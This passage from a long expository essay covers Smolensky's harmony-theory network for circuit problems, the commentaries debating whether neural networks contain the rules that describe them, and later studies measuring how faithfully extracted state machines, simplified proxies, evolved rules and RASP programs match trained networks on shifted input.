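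Riley and Smolensky also expected the network to be less vulnerable than a list of rules to the loss of a single rule, because several atoms influence each decision. In this problem, however, removing the atom for "current down, R1 same, V1 down" leaves the correct answer matching only four atoms, with a harmony of 1.00. The second and third answers in the table never used that atom, so they also have a harmony of 1.00, and the three answers tie. The second answer corresponds to four states because both voltages stay the same, while the other two correspond to one each. With unlimited time, the network would therefore give the correct answer only one time in six.

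The damaged network still gives an answer that fits most of the equations, whereas a chain of rules with a missing rule would stop. But losing one of its 65 atoms reduces its accuracy on this problem from 100 per cent to about 17 per cent. Smolensky described these 65 atoms as a minimal set and thought a realistic model of an expert would have more. Extra atoms that covered the same relations could protect the network against such a loss.

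### What the simulation found

The researchers ran the network 30 times on the well-posed problem. Each run had 400 iterations of 100 updates, or about 500 updates for each of the 79 units. T fell from 4.0, where the units changed almost at random, to 0.25, where Smolensky reported that the features hardly ever changed. K started low, which let atoms become active on approximate matches, and rose to 0.75. The network did even better when K stayed at 0.75, according to work by Peter DeMarzo that Smolensky cites.

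The network gave the correct answer in 28 of the 30 runs. With so few runs, the true success rate on this problem could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 98 per cent. The two errors don't contradict the theorem, because the runs were short and ended at a temperature equal to the gap in harmony between the best answer and the next-best answers. These runs provide the only figures in either paper on how often the network fails when its time is limited.

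Riley and Smolensky compared the network with a production system, a program that applies if-then rules one at a time. The program first infers that the total resistance rises, then uses the conclusions it has already reached to work out the current, then V1 and finally V2. The network has no built-in order, because all its atoms can influence the features from the start. But when averaged over the 30 runs, the features settled in the same order as in the production system, with total resistance and current very close together.

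In Smolensky's explanation, the features that the problem fixes never fluctuate, so they steadily influence the atoms connected to them, and the quantities most directly tied to these features settle first. Once steady, those quantities act much like additional fixed features for the next ones. A rule-level description can therefore predict something about the network's process as well as its answer, even though the network doesn't carry out the rules. The evidence covers only average behaviour on one problem, and individual runs may have settled in other orders.

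Smolensky also measured how sharply the network became more orderly as it cooled. The measure peaked at about the time total resistance and current settled. In physics, such a peak is a sign of a transition such as freezing. According to harmony theory, the network should be cooled slowly through this transition, because a wrong decision made there takes a very long time to undo. A shortage of time should therefore do the most harm if it means cooling quickly through this stage.

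Riley and Smolensky state how the network handles contradictory and insufficient information, and Smolensky's 1986 account derives this behaviour from the harmony function, but neither paper reports trials on such ill-posed problems. The papers also don't compare fast with slow cooling, and Riley and Smolensky list the effect of the schedules for T and K among the things still to be analysed. Smolensky's 1988 claim that the network's performance "degrades gracefully" with limited time rested on the theory, which implies that errors become more likely but gives no rate.

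### How far the proof reaches

The proof relies on atoms that the researchers chose by hand, and it doesn't show that a network could learn them. Harmony theory does include a theorem that, given a fixed set of atoms, none of which is redundant, a training procedure will bring their strengths to the values the theory requires. Smolensky had no such theorem for networks that must also develop their own features, and the circuit network did not use the training procedure.

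The network also answers questions about only one circuit. It has no general representation of Ohm's law to apply to a new resistor, so it needs three separate sets of atoms for the same law. Riley and Smolensky considered this difficulty with manipulating symbols the most serious disadvantage of their approach. They suggested that larger circuits might need several such networks coordinated by a production system, and that the combination would be brittle wherever it relied on the production system.

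The cooling theorem applies to networks with two-way connections whose units search at random for high harmony. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers and does not search for a state that maximises a known function, so it has no equivalent guarantee that more time will eventually produce the right answer.

### Why descriptions of groups of units are approximate

The circuit equations are exact even for a network of only 79 units because they describe the state the network reaches given unlimited time. Smolensky also wanted higher-level descriptions of how the network gets there, in which one variable would stand for a whole group of units. These descriptions become exact only as the number of units grows without bound.

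Smolensky's example is a network that decides between two possibilities. All the features should be +1 for one possibility and −1 for the other. Half of the atoms have only positive connections, and the other half have only negative ones. At high temperatures, the features are a mixture of positive and negative values. When the network cools without any input, nearly all the features take the same value, which is equally likely to be +1 or −1.

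A higher-level description of this network needs just three numbers: the shares of positive and negative atoms that are active, and the average value of the features. These numbers determine the harmony exactly because all the atoms in a group have identical connections. The network's next state is still uncertain, because the individual units change at random and the three numbers fluctuate with them.

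These fluctuations shrink as the groups grow. If the units in a group were independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, their average would typically differ from zero by about 0.1 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000. With infinitely many units, the average would not fluctuate at all, and the three numbers would follow definite laws. Physicists call this the thermodynamic limit. Gas molecules move at random, but a gas contains so many of them that its temperature and pressure behave predictably. An ordinary piece of matter contains around 10²³ particles, far more than any group of units in a network. Smolensky concluded that higher-level concepts give "a useful but significantly limited description of real cognitive processing".

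Besides size, differences between units in a realistic network are an obstacle. Smolensky imagined a network that stores knowledge about rooms, with many atoms for different kitchens. One atom might connect to the features of a conventional oven and another to those of a microwave. A description that combines them into a single "kitchen" unit leaves out these differences, so it would remain approximate even with many more atoms of each kind.

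Ignoring such details also makes the description manageable. A complete table of probabilities for 100 two-valued features would have 2¹⁰⁰ entries. If the features are split into ten separate groups of ten, with a table for each group, the tables have only 10,240 entries in total, but they are enough only if features in different groups don't affect one another. The features of a chair may depend little on those of a sofa in the same room, so the approximation often works. It fails when a dependence between groups matters. Smolensky allowed groups to share features, which captures some of these dependences but makes the description more complicated.

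Smolensky proposed rewriting a network's harmony function in terms of such groups and recording what each simplification leaves out. This would produce a higher-level theory with a statement of where it holds. In 1986 this was still a research programme, and the two-choice network was its only fully worked example.

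## What a breakdown of the rules shows about the network

Nobody has to infer what the circuit network contains, because its designers built it by hand. With a trained network, or a person, most of the evidence is behaviour. Smolensky presented the circuit network, which seems to follow hard rules only under ideal conditions, as an example of something more general. As an argument about systems that nobody designed by hand, his claim becomes:

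1. Under good conditions, the rules predict what the system does.
2. Under bad conditions, they do not.
3. A system that contained the rules would have kept following them.
4. Therefore the system never contained the rules.

Smolensky did not need the third claim for the circuit network, but anyone who applies the argument to an unfamiliar system does.

Rules can predict a system's behaviour well even if the system does not contain them. In a commentary printed with Smolensky's article, the computer scientist David Touretzky gave the example of a thermostat. The rule "turn the furnace on if the temperature is below the setting, and off otherwise" describes the thermostat well, although the device contains no symbols and nothing that interprets rules.

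One rule can fail while others hold, as when the circuit network broke as few equations as possible. Touretzky imagined that the thermostat's switch bounces as it closes, making the heat flicker for a few milliseconds, which the rule does not predict. An observer could ignore the flicker as irrelevant to heating a room or count it as a performance error. The observer could also write a more complicated rule that includes the time since the temperature fell below the setting, or give up on rules and model the contacts and springs. Touretzky thought that Smolensky had given up on rules for language before anyone had found important failures that rules could not describe.

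### Rule-following systems also fail

Classicists, who hold that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols, object that a system can contain rules and still make mistakes. A hypothetical program that closes 20 kinds of bracket illustrates this. It keeps a list of unclosed brackets and closes the most recent one first, as the bracket rule requires. But the list has room for only 10, and when it is full the program discards the oldest. If a string opens 12 brackets in a row and then closes them all, the program gets the first 10 closing brackets right and has to guess the last two, for an average accuracy of about 84 per cent. With 20 opening brackets, the average falls to 52.5 per cent.

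Random faults also cause a gradual decline. If each step of a rule-following program has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, and one error makes the answer wrong, the program will solve about 61 per cent of 50-step problems and 37 per cent of 100-step problems. This decline is exponential, like the one Laber and colleagues found when language models judged long bracket strings. A program can also apply its rules correctly to a false fact and reach a false conclusion. All these programs contain the rules, so the third claim in the argument is false.

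In his commentary on Smolensky's article, Robert Freidin discussed PARSNIP, a network that learned from English sentences. It could reproduce new sentences with one clause inside another, such as "the boy the dog bit yelled", but failed with two, as in "the boy the dog the cat scratched bit yelled". English grammar does not distinguish between these cases, so Freidin concluded that PARSNIP had not learned a grammar in the usual sense. But people also find the second sentence unacceptable, and Freidin held that this has nothing to do with their grammar. Touretzky called people's difficulty an obvious limitation of the implementation. If that explains people's difficulty, a similar limitation could explain PARSNIP's failure, so the failure alone does not show that PARSNIP had not learned a grammar.

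Sensible behaviour under bad conditions gives some support to the idea of soft constraints. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a network that classifies animals by their features. Given unusual features that are still closest to a donkey's, it will probably classify the animal as a donkey, whereas conventional programs are more likely to crash over small faults in their input or code. Smolensky accepted that programmers can soften a rule-based system, for example by giving its rules numerical strengths, but only by adding machinery for the purpose. In another commentary, Robert Lindsay answered that adding machinery is how symbolic modellers normally work, and called this "a serious concession".

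The classical objection also has a weakness. Smolensky's use of the word "competence" reminded Lawrence Hunter, another commentator, of how the linguist Noam Chomsky had protected his theory of language from its incorrect predictions about behaviour. If every error can be attributed to a memory limit or a hardware fault, no behaviour could show that a rule is absent. A classicist therefore has to specify the limit and predict errors from it, as one can for the program with room for ten brackets.

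### Whether a network implements a symbolic program

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental states must have parts, much as sentences have words. On their view, a network could explain thinking only by implementing a system that manipulates symbols, as electronic circuits run a program. Georges Rey's commentary gives an example of what the parts are supposed to explain. People who think that one person loves everyone will ordinarily also think that everyone has someone who loves them, but the reverse does not hold. In a symbolic account, the two thoughts differ in structure, and the structure determines what follows from each.

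Smolensky answered that this argument applies only to networks in which single units stand for whole concepts. In other networks a concept is a pattern across many units, and its parts are only approximate. Using an example Pylyshyn had suggested, he subtracted a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee to find its representation of coffee. The remainder includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain, so it represents coffee in a cup. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. These patterns are similar enough to have similar effects, but none is a fixed symbol for coffee that a rule could apply to in every context.

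Jay Rueckl's commentary gives an invented example in which a symbol corresponds to four active units, which connect to an output unit with weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The output unit switches on when its total input exceeds 1. The full pattern gives 1.5. Without the first unit the total is 0.6 and the output unit stays off, but without the last it is 1.3 and the output unit switches on. Three-quarters of the pattern is present in both cases, so a description that records only how much of the symbol is present cannot predict the output. This problem arises only with degraded input, because good input always activates the whole pattern.

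Antony and Levine, who called explanations based on merely approximate rules a fantasy, described two ways in which rules could be approximate and still real. The rules might describe an idealised system whose physical parts sometimes fail, or they might describe one part of a larger system and so be unable to predict the behaviour of the whole. Rai and colleagues found an attention head in CodeLlama-7b that other components sometimes outweighed, which fits the second possibility fairly well.

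Robert Van Gulick pointed out that Smolensky's view strictly contradicts the implementation view only if we demand an exact description. He doubted that an exact formal description of the mind exists at any level. His doubt is weaker for artificial networks, whose output follows from their units and weights, apart from any deliberate randomness.

Eric Dietrich and Chris Fields objected instead that a researcher with enough time could calculate concept-level behaviour to any precision, given exact equations for the units and a fixed translation from activity patterns to concepts. That seems right, but the calculation would still rely on the equations for the units, and it might not yield a rule short enough to be useful.

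In *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1988) wondered whether even the theory of the units would be complete, and compared it to the specification of a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. For one common type, the specification doesn't define the result when the signals to store 0 and 1 arrive together, but engineers still accept that the circuit stores a bit the rest of the time.

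Stephen Stich drew a more radical conclusion than Smolensky did. He argued that if networks predict thinking better than symbolic theories do, mental symbols do not exist, just as caloric, the fluid that Lavoisier believed to cause heat, does not exist. Theories about caloric made increasingly accurate predictions until the theory of molecular motion replaced them. But the things a theory describes may exist even when failed predictions show that the theory is wrong. Stich acknowledged that astronomers still believed in planets after rejecting Ptolemy's account of how they move, and that philosophers have no accepted test for distinguishing cases like caloric from cases like the planets.

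Stich therefore also argued that when a network learns to change its answer to a question, weights change throughout it, and no identifiable cluster of units stands for the old belief or the new one. McCarthy responded by imagining an ordinary computer with a holographic memory, in which no instruction has its own location. The computer would still run the same programs, so storing information in a distributed way does not by itself show that a system lacks symbols.

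### Two meanings of competence

Linguists use "competence" to mean a speaker's knowledge of a language. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft commentary with notes attached, McCarthy (1987) remarked that Smolensky's distinction between competence and performance seems to differ from the linguists' and to separate "two levels of performance description".

The circuit network supports this reading, because the circuit equations describe its behaviour only under ideal conditions, while the update rule for its units describes it under all conditions. A linguist's theory of competence describes knowledge that the speaker has, which affects speech together with memory and other factors. If a competence theory instead describes only behaviour under ideal conditions, its failure under other conditions shows where the theory stops applying and is not evidence about stored knowledge.

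Rey described Smolensky as reversing the usual classicist position, which looks for laws of competence and treats performance as the result of competence interacting with other things. Smolensky expected to find the laws in performance, with competence as a special case. Rey noted that a special case can still be exact, as the circuit equations are. But he doubted that human reasoning works this way, because people who have grasped a form of inference can apply it to an indefinite variety of cases.

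William Lycan was more sympathetic. He thought the approach explained a good deal about competence and performance, and that psychological laws could hold under the "natural if extreme idealizations" of well-posed problems and unlimited time.

### The past tense as a test case

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that learned to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. It had no separate rule for adding *-ed*. Smolensky's example of children who switch from "went" to "goed" came from work on this network.

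Alan Prince and Steven Pinker replied in their commentary that rules predict the same mistake. "The past tense of *go* is *went*" and "add *-ed* to any verb" both apply to *go*, and a further principle decides between the general rule and the special case. Adding a rule can therefore change how a child forms the past tense of a verb they already knew. On the traditional account, children first memorise past tenses and later form the general rule. They also rejected the network-based explanation of the timing, which requires the verbs children hear to shift from mostly irregular to mostly regular. Prince and Pinker said the proportions do not change.

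"Goed" is thus poor evidence for either side, but some of the network's other mistakes are more informative. It produced "membled" as the past tense of *mail* and "toureder" as the past tense of *tour*. Someone who applied the *-ed* rule carelessly might say "mail" or "mailded", but would hardly say "membled". Prince and Pinker's explanation was that the network activated the features of several competing past tenses at once and could not keep them apart. For *sing*, the competing forms might include *sang*, *sung* and *singed*.

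Other problems came from the way the network represented words. Each unit stood for features of three neighbouring sounds and could only be on or off. If letters stand in for sounds and # marks the edge of a word, *slit* consists of #sl, sli, lit and it#, while *silt* consists of #si, sil, ilt and lt#. The two words sound similar but share no sequence, so in this representation they are no more alike than *bird* and *clam*. The network also could not distinguish *albal* from *albalbal*, two words in Oykangand, an Australian language. *Albal* consists of #al, alb, lba, bal and al#. *Albalbal* consists of the same five sequences, with three of them repeated, and the network could not count repetitions.

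A representation based only on sound also fails to separate *ring* from *wring*, which have different past tenses. And it gives the wrong past tense for *high-stick*, as in a hockey player who "high-sticked" an opponent. *Stick* normally becomes *stuck*, but verbs formed from nouns take the regular ending, so a speaker has to disregard the similarity in sound to the ordinary verb.

Prince and Pinker concluded that networks need the machinery of symbol systems, including a symbol for each word that is distinct from the word's features. The mistakes are stronger evidence that this network did not produce "membled" by applying a separate *-ed* rule than they are about networks in general. B. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argued in their commentary that a network's success with past tenses would be due as much to the features its designers chose as to how it computes, and the same must be true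 of its failures. Prince and Pinker's commentary also lists kinds of mistake without error rates, so it does not establish how often the *-ed* rule would have predicted the network's answer.

Later networks avoid some of these difficulties. A transformer represents each position separately, so it can distinguish *albal* from *albalbal* without units that combine each sound with its neighbours. It can also use the rest of the sentence to choose between verbs that sound alike. Objections to how the 1986 network represented words therefore do not apply to transformers.

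### More than one kind of brittleness

Connectionists often criticised symbolic programs as brittle. McCarthy complained that "brittle" has no single meaning, and that connectionism seemed to deal only with the kind of brittleness that partial conclusions can relieve. One of Smolensky's examples, a network that represented rooms by 40 features, tolerated partial information. Given only that a room had a ceiling and an oven, it inferred that the room also had a coffee cup and no fireplace.

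McCarthy asked how the same network could learn that a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. Its inputs described only one room at a time, so it could not represent a relation between rooms, and researchers might have to build an entirely different network. In his printed commentary, he used the term "elaboration tolerance" for the missing ability to extend a representation to cover additional phenomena.

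McCarthy's second example concerned NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English by adjusting 20,000 weights. An English speaker who learns that Q stands for a "ch" sound in Chinese names can immediately apply this when reading aloud, without adjusting thousands of connections. McCarthy later noted that Smolensky's reply to the commentaries did not address words with special pronunciations, and he thought Prince and Pinker's "high-sticked" was an even stronger example. Current language models can follow such an instruction in a prompt without changing their weights, so the limitation does not apply to neural networks in general.

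A system can thus be robust in one way and brittle in another. We would expect a network that works by soft constraints to fill in the missing features of a room, while applying a newly stated convention to any name at once looks more like following a rule. Smolensky allowed for both in the same network, since he thought it could store a rule as a pattern of activity and carry it out. We could then infer little from a breakdown in one task about how the network performs the other.

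### Observations that would favour each reading

The program with room for ten brackets makes errors only on the brackets that were opened first, whatever their kind, and a longer list removes the errors without any new training. If a network's errors had this pattern, they would be evidence for a rule with limited memory. Blends like "membled" would be evidence for soft constraints, as would errors that depended on how common each kind of bracket was in training or on which combinations had occurred together.

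The positions of even a few errors can be strong evidence for one account over another. Suppose the limited-memory account predicts that 95 per cent of errors will fall on the earliest brackets, while the soft-constraint account predicts 50 per cent. If ten independent errors all fall there, the likelihood ratio is (0.95/0.5)¹⁰, or about 610 to 1, in favour of limited memory. Both accounts predict that accuracy will fall with depth, so observing that fall does not help distinguish them.

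Extra time would help both a slow rule-following program and the circuit network, so improvement with extra time does little to distinguish them. A better test is to damage the same proportion of an internal pattern in different places. If the output depends heavily on which part is missing, as in Rueckl's argument, a rule about whole symbols leaves out something that affects behaviour.

Researchers can also repeat interchange interventions on inputs where the network makes mistakes. If changing the stored nesting depth still alters the output as the bracket rule predicts, the network is probably still using depth and the errors arise elsewhere. If it doesn't, the description of the internal steps has failed too.

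The average accuracy that Friedman and colleagues reported for deeper strings fits both readings, because it does not show which brackets their networks got wrong or what the networks predicted instead.

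## Networks compared with simplified or extracted versions of themselves

Accuracy figures don't show what a network does when it is wrong. To study this, researchers can build a simpler version of the trained network, such as a small state machine, a list of if-then rules or a copy with coarser internal values. They run both versions on the same inputs, first typical and then shifted, and measure the simpler version's fidelity, or how often its outputs match the network's, in each condition.

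### State machines extracted from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each character. A finite-state machine works similarly but has a limited number of separate states. Its current state and the character it reads determine its next state, and it accepts or rejects the string according to the state it ends in. A machine that checks whether a string has an odd number of ones needs only two states.

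In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed dividing the range of each number in a network's state into equal intervals and treating each combination of intervals as one state of a machine. Their method starts from the network's initial state, tries every character, records which combination comes next, and continues from there. They demonstrated it on networks with eight numbers in their state. With 50 numbers, even two intervals each would give about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) combinations.

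Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran this method for 1,000 seconds on each of their networks, the smallest of which had a state of 50 numbers, and it never finished. The partial machines it produced often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no strings of 1,000 characters. On the strings they covered, they often agreed with the network more than 99 per cent of the time. But a machine that large is hardly easier to understand than the network, and it may have had a separate state for nearly every network state found during extraction, which would make it little more than a record of them.

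Weiss and colleagues instead used the network to answer queries from L*, an algorithm that learns a state machine. The first kind of query is whether the network accepts a particular string, which only requires running the network. The second is whether a proposed machine matches the network on all strings and, if not, where they differ. Checking every string is impossible, so the method approximates the answer using a second, rougher machine, made by dividing the network's possible states into regions.

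The method searches for a string on which the two machines give different outputs, then runs the network on it. If the network's output differs from the proposed machine's, the string is a counterexample, and L* uses it to improve the proposed machine. If the network's output differs from the rough machine's, the method splits one of the regions and searches again. The loop ends when the two machines agree or time runs out. Every counterexample shows a real difference between the proposed machine and the network, but agreement between the machines does not prove that either one matches the network on every string.

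One network had learned to recognise balanced parentheses mixed with letters from about 44,600 strings nested up to 11 deep. The proposed machines handled parentheses correctly up to a limited depth, and counterexamples such as `((()))` raised the limit one level at a time. After 400 seconds the machine had reached depth eight and agreed with the network on 99.98 per cent of the training strings. With counterexamples found by random sampling instead, the machine reached only depth two and agreed on 87 per cent. The guided search also found an unbalanced string that the network accepted, although the network had classified every training string correctly.

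Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and was right on all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings. Yet it accepted `25.net`, `5x.nem` and `2hs.net`, none of which contains an @ sign, and the method found each of them in less than four seconds. The rule "accept only email addresses" had perfect fidelity on the test set but failed on these strings of six or seven characters. Weiss and colleagues made the negative examples by altering valid addresses, so the test set contained the same kinds of invalid string as the training set.

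The extraction did not produce a better rule for this network. After about three minutes, it had a 134-state machine whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, although the network made no mistakes on them. Even when a network is perfectly accurate on typical input, this method may therefore fail to find a small machine that describes its behaviour on that input.

When a network has learned a simple language well, however, a machine extracted from it can still match its behaviour on strings much longer than those in the original data. The researchers also trained networks on randomly generated languages, each of which a ten-state machine can recognise exactly, and selected networks by their accuracy on strings of up to 28 characters. For one set of nine networks, the extracted machines agreed with the networks on about 99.9 per cent of random strings of 1,000 characters.

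### State machines extracted from transformers

A transformer has no state carried from one character to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the activations just before its output layer in place of one. They also adapted L* to machines that give an output label in every state. They trained small transformers on 32-character strings, then measured accuracy and fidelity on the last ten positions of 100-character strings.

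The transformers were right at 46 per cent of those positions on parity, the odd-or-even task. In two of three runs, the extraction returned the correct two-state machine. On average, the extracted machines agreed with the transformers at 50 per cent of the positions, no better than guessing between two answers. The search for counterexamples starts with short strings, where the transformers follow the parity rule, so it can finish before reaching the lengths at which they stop following it.

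Transformers trained only on strings of ones gave the opposite result. The correct machine for this language has a second state, which it enters at the first zero and never leaves. On test strings containing zeros, the transformers were wrong at all of the last ten positions (0 per cent accuracy). The extracted machines lacked the second state too, and matched the transformers' output at every position (100 per cent fidelity).

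A machine with one state always gives the same answer, so this description is trivial but complete. The extraction could find it because L* generates its own strings and is not limited to the training data. Descriptions fitted only to typical input lack this advantage.

### Simplified copies of a bracket network

Friedman and colleagues used the transformers with twenty kinds of bracket and a maximum training depth of ten to test descriptions fitted to typical input. They simplified the attention head in the second layer, which is used to locate the bracket that must be closed next. The head computes a list of 32 numbers, called a query, for each position, and another list, called a key, for each position it can draw on. It draws more on positions whose keys better match the query.

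The researchers made three kinds of simplified proxy:

- Singular value decomposition finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most. The proxy keeps the first few directions and discards the rest.
- Clustering sorts similar keys into groups, and likewise similar queries. The proxy replaces each key or query with the centre of its group.
- One-hot attention draws on the single best-matching position and ignores all others.

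They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

Each test set had 20,000 strings. The first set used patterns of opening and closing brackets that had appeared in training, but with different kinds of bracket. For example, `([])` and `[()]` share a pattern. Other sets had new patterns within the same maximum nesting depth, and a final set had deeper nesting. The researchers split the new patterns into strings of up to 32 characters and longer ones because strings with familiar patterns were all short, and greater length could otherwise have explained any loss of fidelity.

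The first kind of proxy used only four of the 32 dimensions and matched the network's predictions in nearly 100 per cent of cases with familiar patterns. On new patterns the network remained almost perfectly accurate, but the proxy often disagreed with it, even on short strings. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who had studied either proxy would have expected the network to generalise worse than it did.

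The proxy with one-hot attention matched the network on new patterns and diverged only on more deeply nested strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the network often gave the correct bracket the most weight, but the combined influence of other brackets sometimes produced a wrong answer. The proxy ignored these weaker influences. The rule "copy the most recent unmatched bracket" therefore describes the strongest influence correctly but can still mispredict the network's output, as we would expect if many soft constraints compete in the network.

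At shallower depths, the networks' errors also differed from those expected of a program that follows a bracket rule with limited memory. Such a program would fail on the brackets opened first once its list of brackets was full. When the network was wrong, its head tended to favour a bracket two levels too high or too low. An even number of characters always separates two matching brackets, so knowing whether a depth is odd or even rules out about half of the candidates. The network strongly represented whether a depth was odd or even, and it seems to have confused neighbouring depths that were both odd or both even.

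A proxy with eight dimensions made similar mistakes to the network at shallow depths, which is better evidence that it resembles the network than agreement on correct answers. But beyond depth ten its errors no longer resembled the network's, and at depths 11 and 12 it failed on many brackets that the network closed correctly.

### Code in unfamiliar languages

To see whether the same thing happens in a more practical task, Friedman and colleagues trained larger transformers to predict the next character of code. They trained the networks on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, then tested them on new Java functions, more deeply nested Java functions, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and counted agreement with the original network only where the original was right.

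Agreement was consistently lower in the unfamiliar languages than in Java. The gap was largest for closing brackets and names already used in the function, and smaller for spaces and reserved words such as `return`, which may depend more on nearby text. The proxies showed no clear gap on deeper Java functions. In human-written code, the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so coarser attention may do less harm than in artificial bracket strings.

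One head mattered much more than the others for repeated names. It appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever followed it. When the researchers kept only 16 of the head's 64 dimensions, agreement with the original network on repeated names fell to 75 per cent in Java and to as low as 61 per cent in the other languages. The simplified description was already poor on familiar input, and it underestimated how well the network's copying would work on unfamiliar input.

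These figures exclude the network's mistakes, so they cannot show whether a proxy predicts those mistakes. In a separate analysis of closing brackets, proxy and network agreed less often when the network was wrong, although the gap in agreement between familiar and unfamiliar input was generally smaller in those cases. Simplifying every head at once could also produce larger differences than simplifying one.

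Some kinds of new input did not make the simplified proxies less faithful. One network, trained to turn instructions such as "turn thrice" into a sequence of commands, had seen the verb "jump" in training only as an isolated word, but handled it in new combinations with about 99 per cent accuracy. Its proxies were as faithful on these combinations as on familiar instructions. Earlier work had found that networks that pass this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs would also cover "jump". When another network had to produce longer sequences than in training, its proxies were slightly but consistently less faithful.

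### How simplification discards what matters elsewhere

Singular value decomposition keeps the directions in which a network's internal values vary most across inputs. Suppose one value is always +10 or −10 and another is always +1 or −1, with each sign equally common. Their variances are 100 and 1, so a proxy that keeps only the first preserves about 99 per cent of the total variance. If the network's answer depends only on the first value for typical input but on the second for shifted input, the proxy will have perfect fidelity on typical input but lack the information needed to match the network on shifted input.

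A feature can account for little of the variance in a network's activations and still be important to its output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on lists of 32 ones and zeros to report two features at once. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variance in their last hidden layer.

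The researchers then kept only the directions of greatest variance in that layer. With two directions, a network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it was no better than chance on the hard feature until they kept at least four. Removing the top directions instead reduced accuracy more on the easy feature. A plot of the top two directions showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign that the network had learned the hard one.

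Learning order explains part of this difference. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Hard features can also be represented in more ways, which spreads them across several patterns of activity. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the bracket proxies failed for a similar reason, if difficult strings depend on features that are harder to compute and so have less variance. They did not test their own networks on shifted input, so their results show how the information could be lost but do not prove that this happened in the bracket networks.

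A second cause is that the network may not use a direction at all on typical input, for example one it needs only to separate depths beyond ten. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to deeper strings as well might reduce the gap in some cases. This would help only with anticipated shifts, and the simplification might still discard features that have little variance overall but matter on rare inputs.

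### Rules that outperform the network they describe

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) extracts rules from a network by a form of artificial evolution. Each rule has conditions on the input, such as a measurement being above a threshold, and counts as a vote for a diagnosis when they are met. The method starts with a population of rule sets, keeps those that best match the network's answers, whether or not those answers are right, and combines and alters them over 200 generations.

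The researchers used three sets of clinical data. They trained each network on cases in which every measurement was near the middle of its range, and kept cases with extreme values for the shifted test. The table gives average accuracy when the middle group contained 80 per cent of the data. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Data | Network, typical | Rules, typical | Network, shifted | Rules, shifted | Highest possible fidelity, shifted |
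|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 100% | 94.7% | 75.9% | 90.9% | 85.0% |
| Heart disease | 88.8% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% | 94.8% |
| Diabetes | 74.9% | 72.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 99.2% |

The rules were more accurate than the network on shifted data in seven of nine comparisons, which covered three data sets, each divided in three ways. The rules would therefore suit a hospital that wants to replace the network, since they are easier to inspect and make fewer mistakes on unusual patients. But if the hospital keeps the network and uses the rules to predict its diagnoses, the rules will often predict a correct diagnosis when the network gives a wrong one.

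Kodavanti and colleagues used fidelity to guide the evolution but report only accuracy on the test data, which still puts an upper limit on fidelity. If two systems have accuracies *a* and *b*, they must disagree on at least |*a* − *b*| of the cases, so fidelity cannot exceed 1 − |*a* − *b*|. On typical breast cancer data the network was always right, so fidelity equalled the rules' accuracy, 94.7 per cent. On shifted data fidelity was at most 85.0 per cent, at least 9.7 points lower.

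The limit is lower for agreement on errors. The network was wrong on 24.1 per cent of the shifted breast cancer cases and the rules on 9.1 per cent, so even if the rules erred only where the network did, they matched at most 38 per cent of its mistakes. Similar accuracies do not guarantee high fidelity. With two possible answers, systems with accuracies *a* and *b* agree on at least |*a* + *b* − 1| of the cases. The accuracies on the shifted diabetes data are compatible with any fidelity from 39 to 99 per cent.

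In a second experiment, the researchers also rewarded rule sets for having fewer conditions. For breast cancer, this reduced the average number of conditions from about 39 to 1.5. Accuracy on shifted data rose slightly, to 92.5 per cent, but fidelity to the network could now be no higher than 83.4 per cent.

In a third experiment, the researchers used random combinations of measurements within the original ranges instead of real patients' data, and recorded the network's answers to them. Rules evolved on these inputs were less accurate on the shifted breast cancer data, at 86.7 per cent. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the general loss of accuracy to the rules matching the network's behaviour in regions where it had little training data and was often wrong. A description of the network should reproduce those mistakes, even though they make the rules a worse replacement for it. The researchers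 did not measure fidelity on the shifted cases, so it is unknown whether these rules reproduced the mistakes more often than the first set did.

### Programs recovered from transformers

A program can describe a procedure for strings of any length, so it is a natural candidate for predicting behaviour beyond the training range. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers such programs from small transformers trained on single tasks. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer's attention heads and the components that work on each position separately.

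The method first rewrites the whole transformer as a program. The program is exact if a step that rescales the network's internal values can be replaced by a linear one. It is long because it lists every path that information can take through the layers. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer gave a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes lines that hardly affect the output and, where it can, replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations. In this case, three lines remained, which count the characters and choose the most common one.

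Another program describes a transformer trained on one kind of bracket nested at most four deep. It computes the shares of the text so far that are opening brackets, closing brackets and the single start marker. An opening bracket may come next if openings exceed closings by less than four, a limit expressed as four times the number of start markers. A closing bracket may come next if there are more openings than closings, and the string may end if the numbers are equal.

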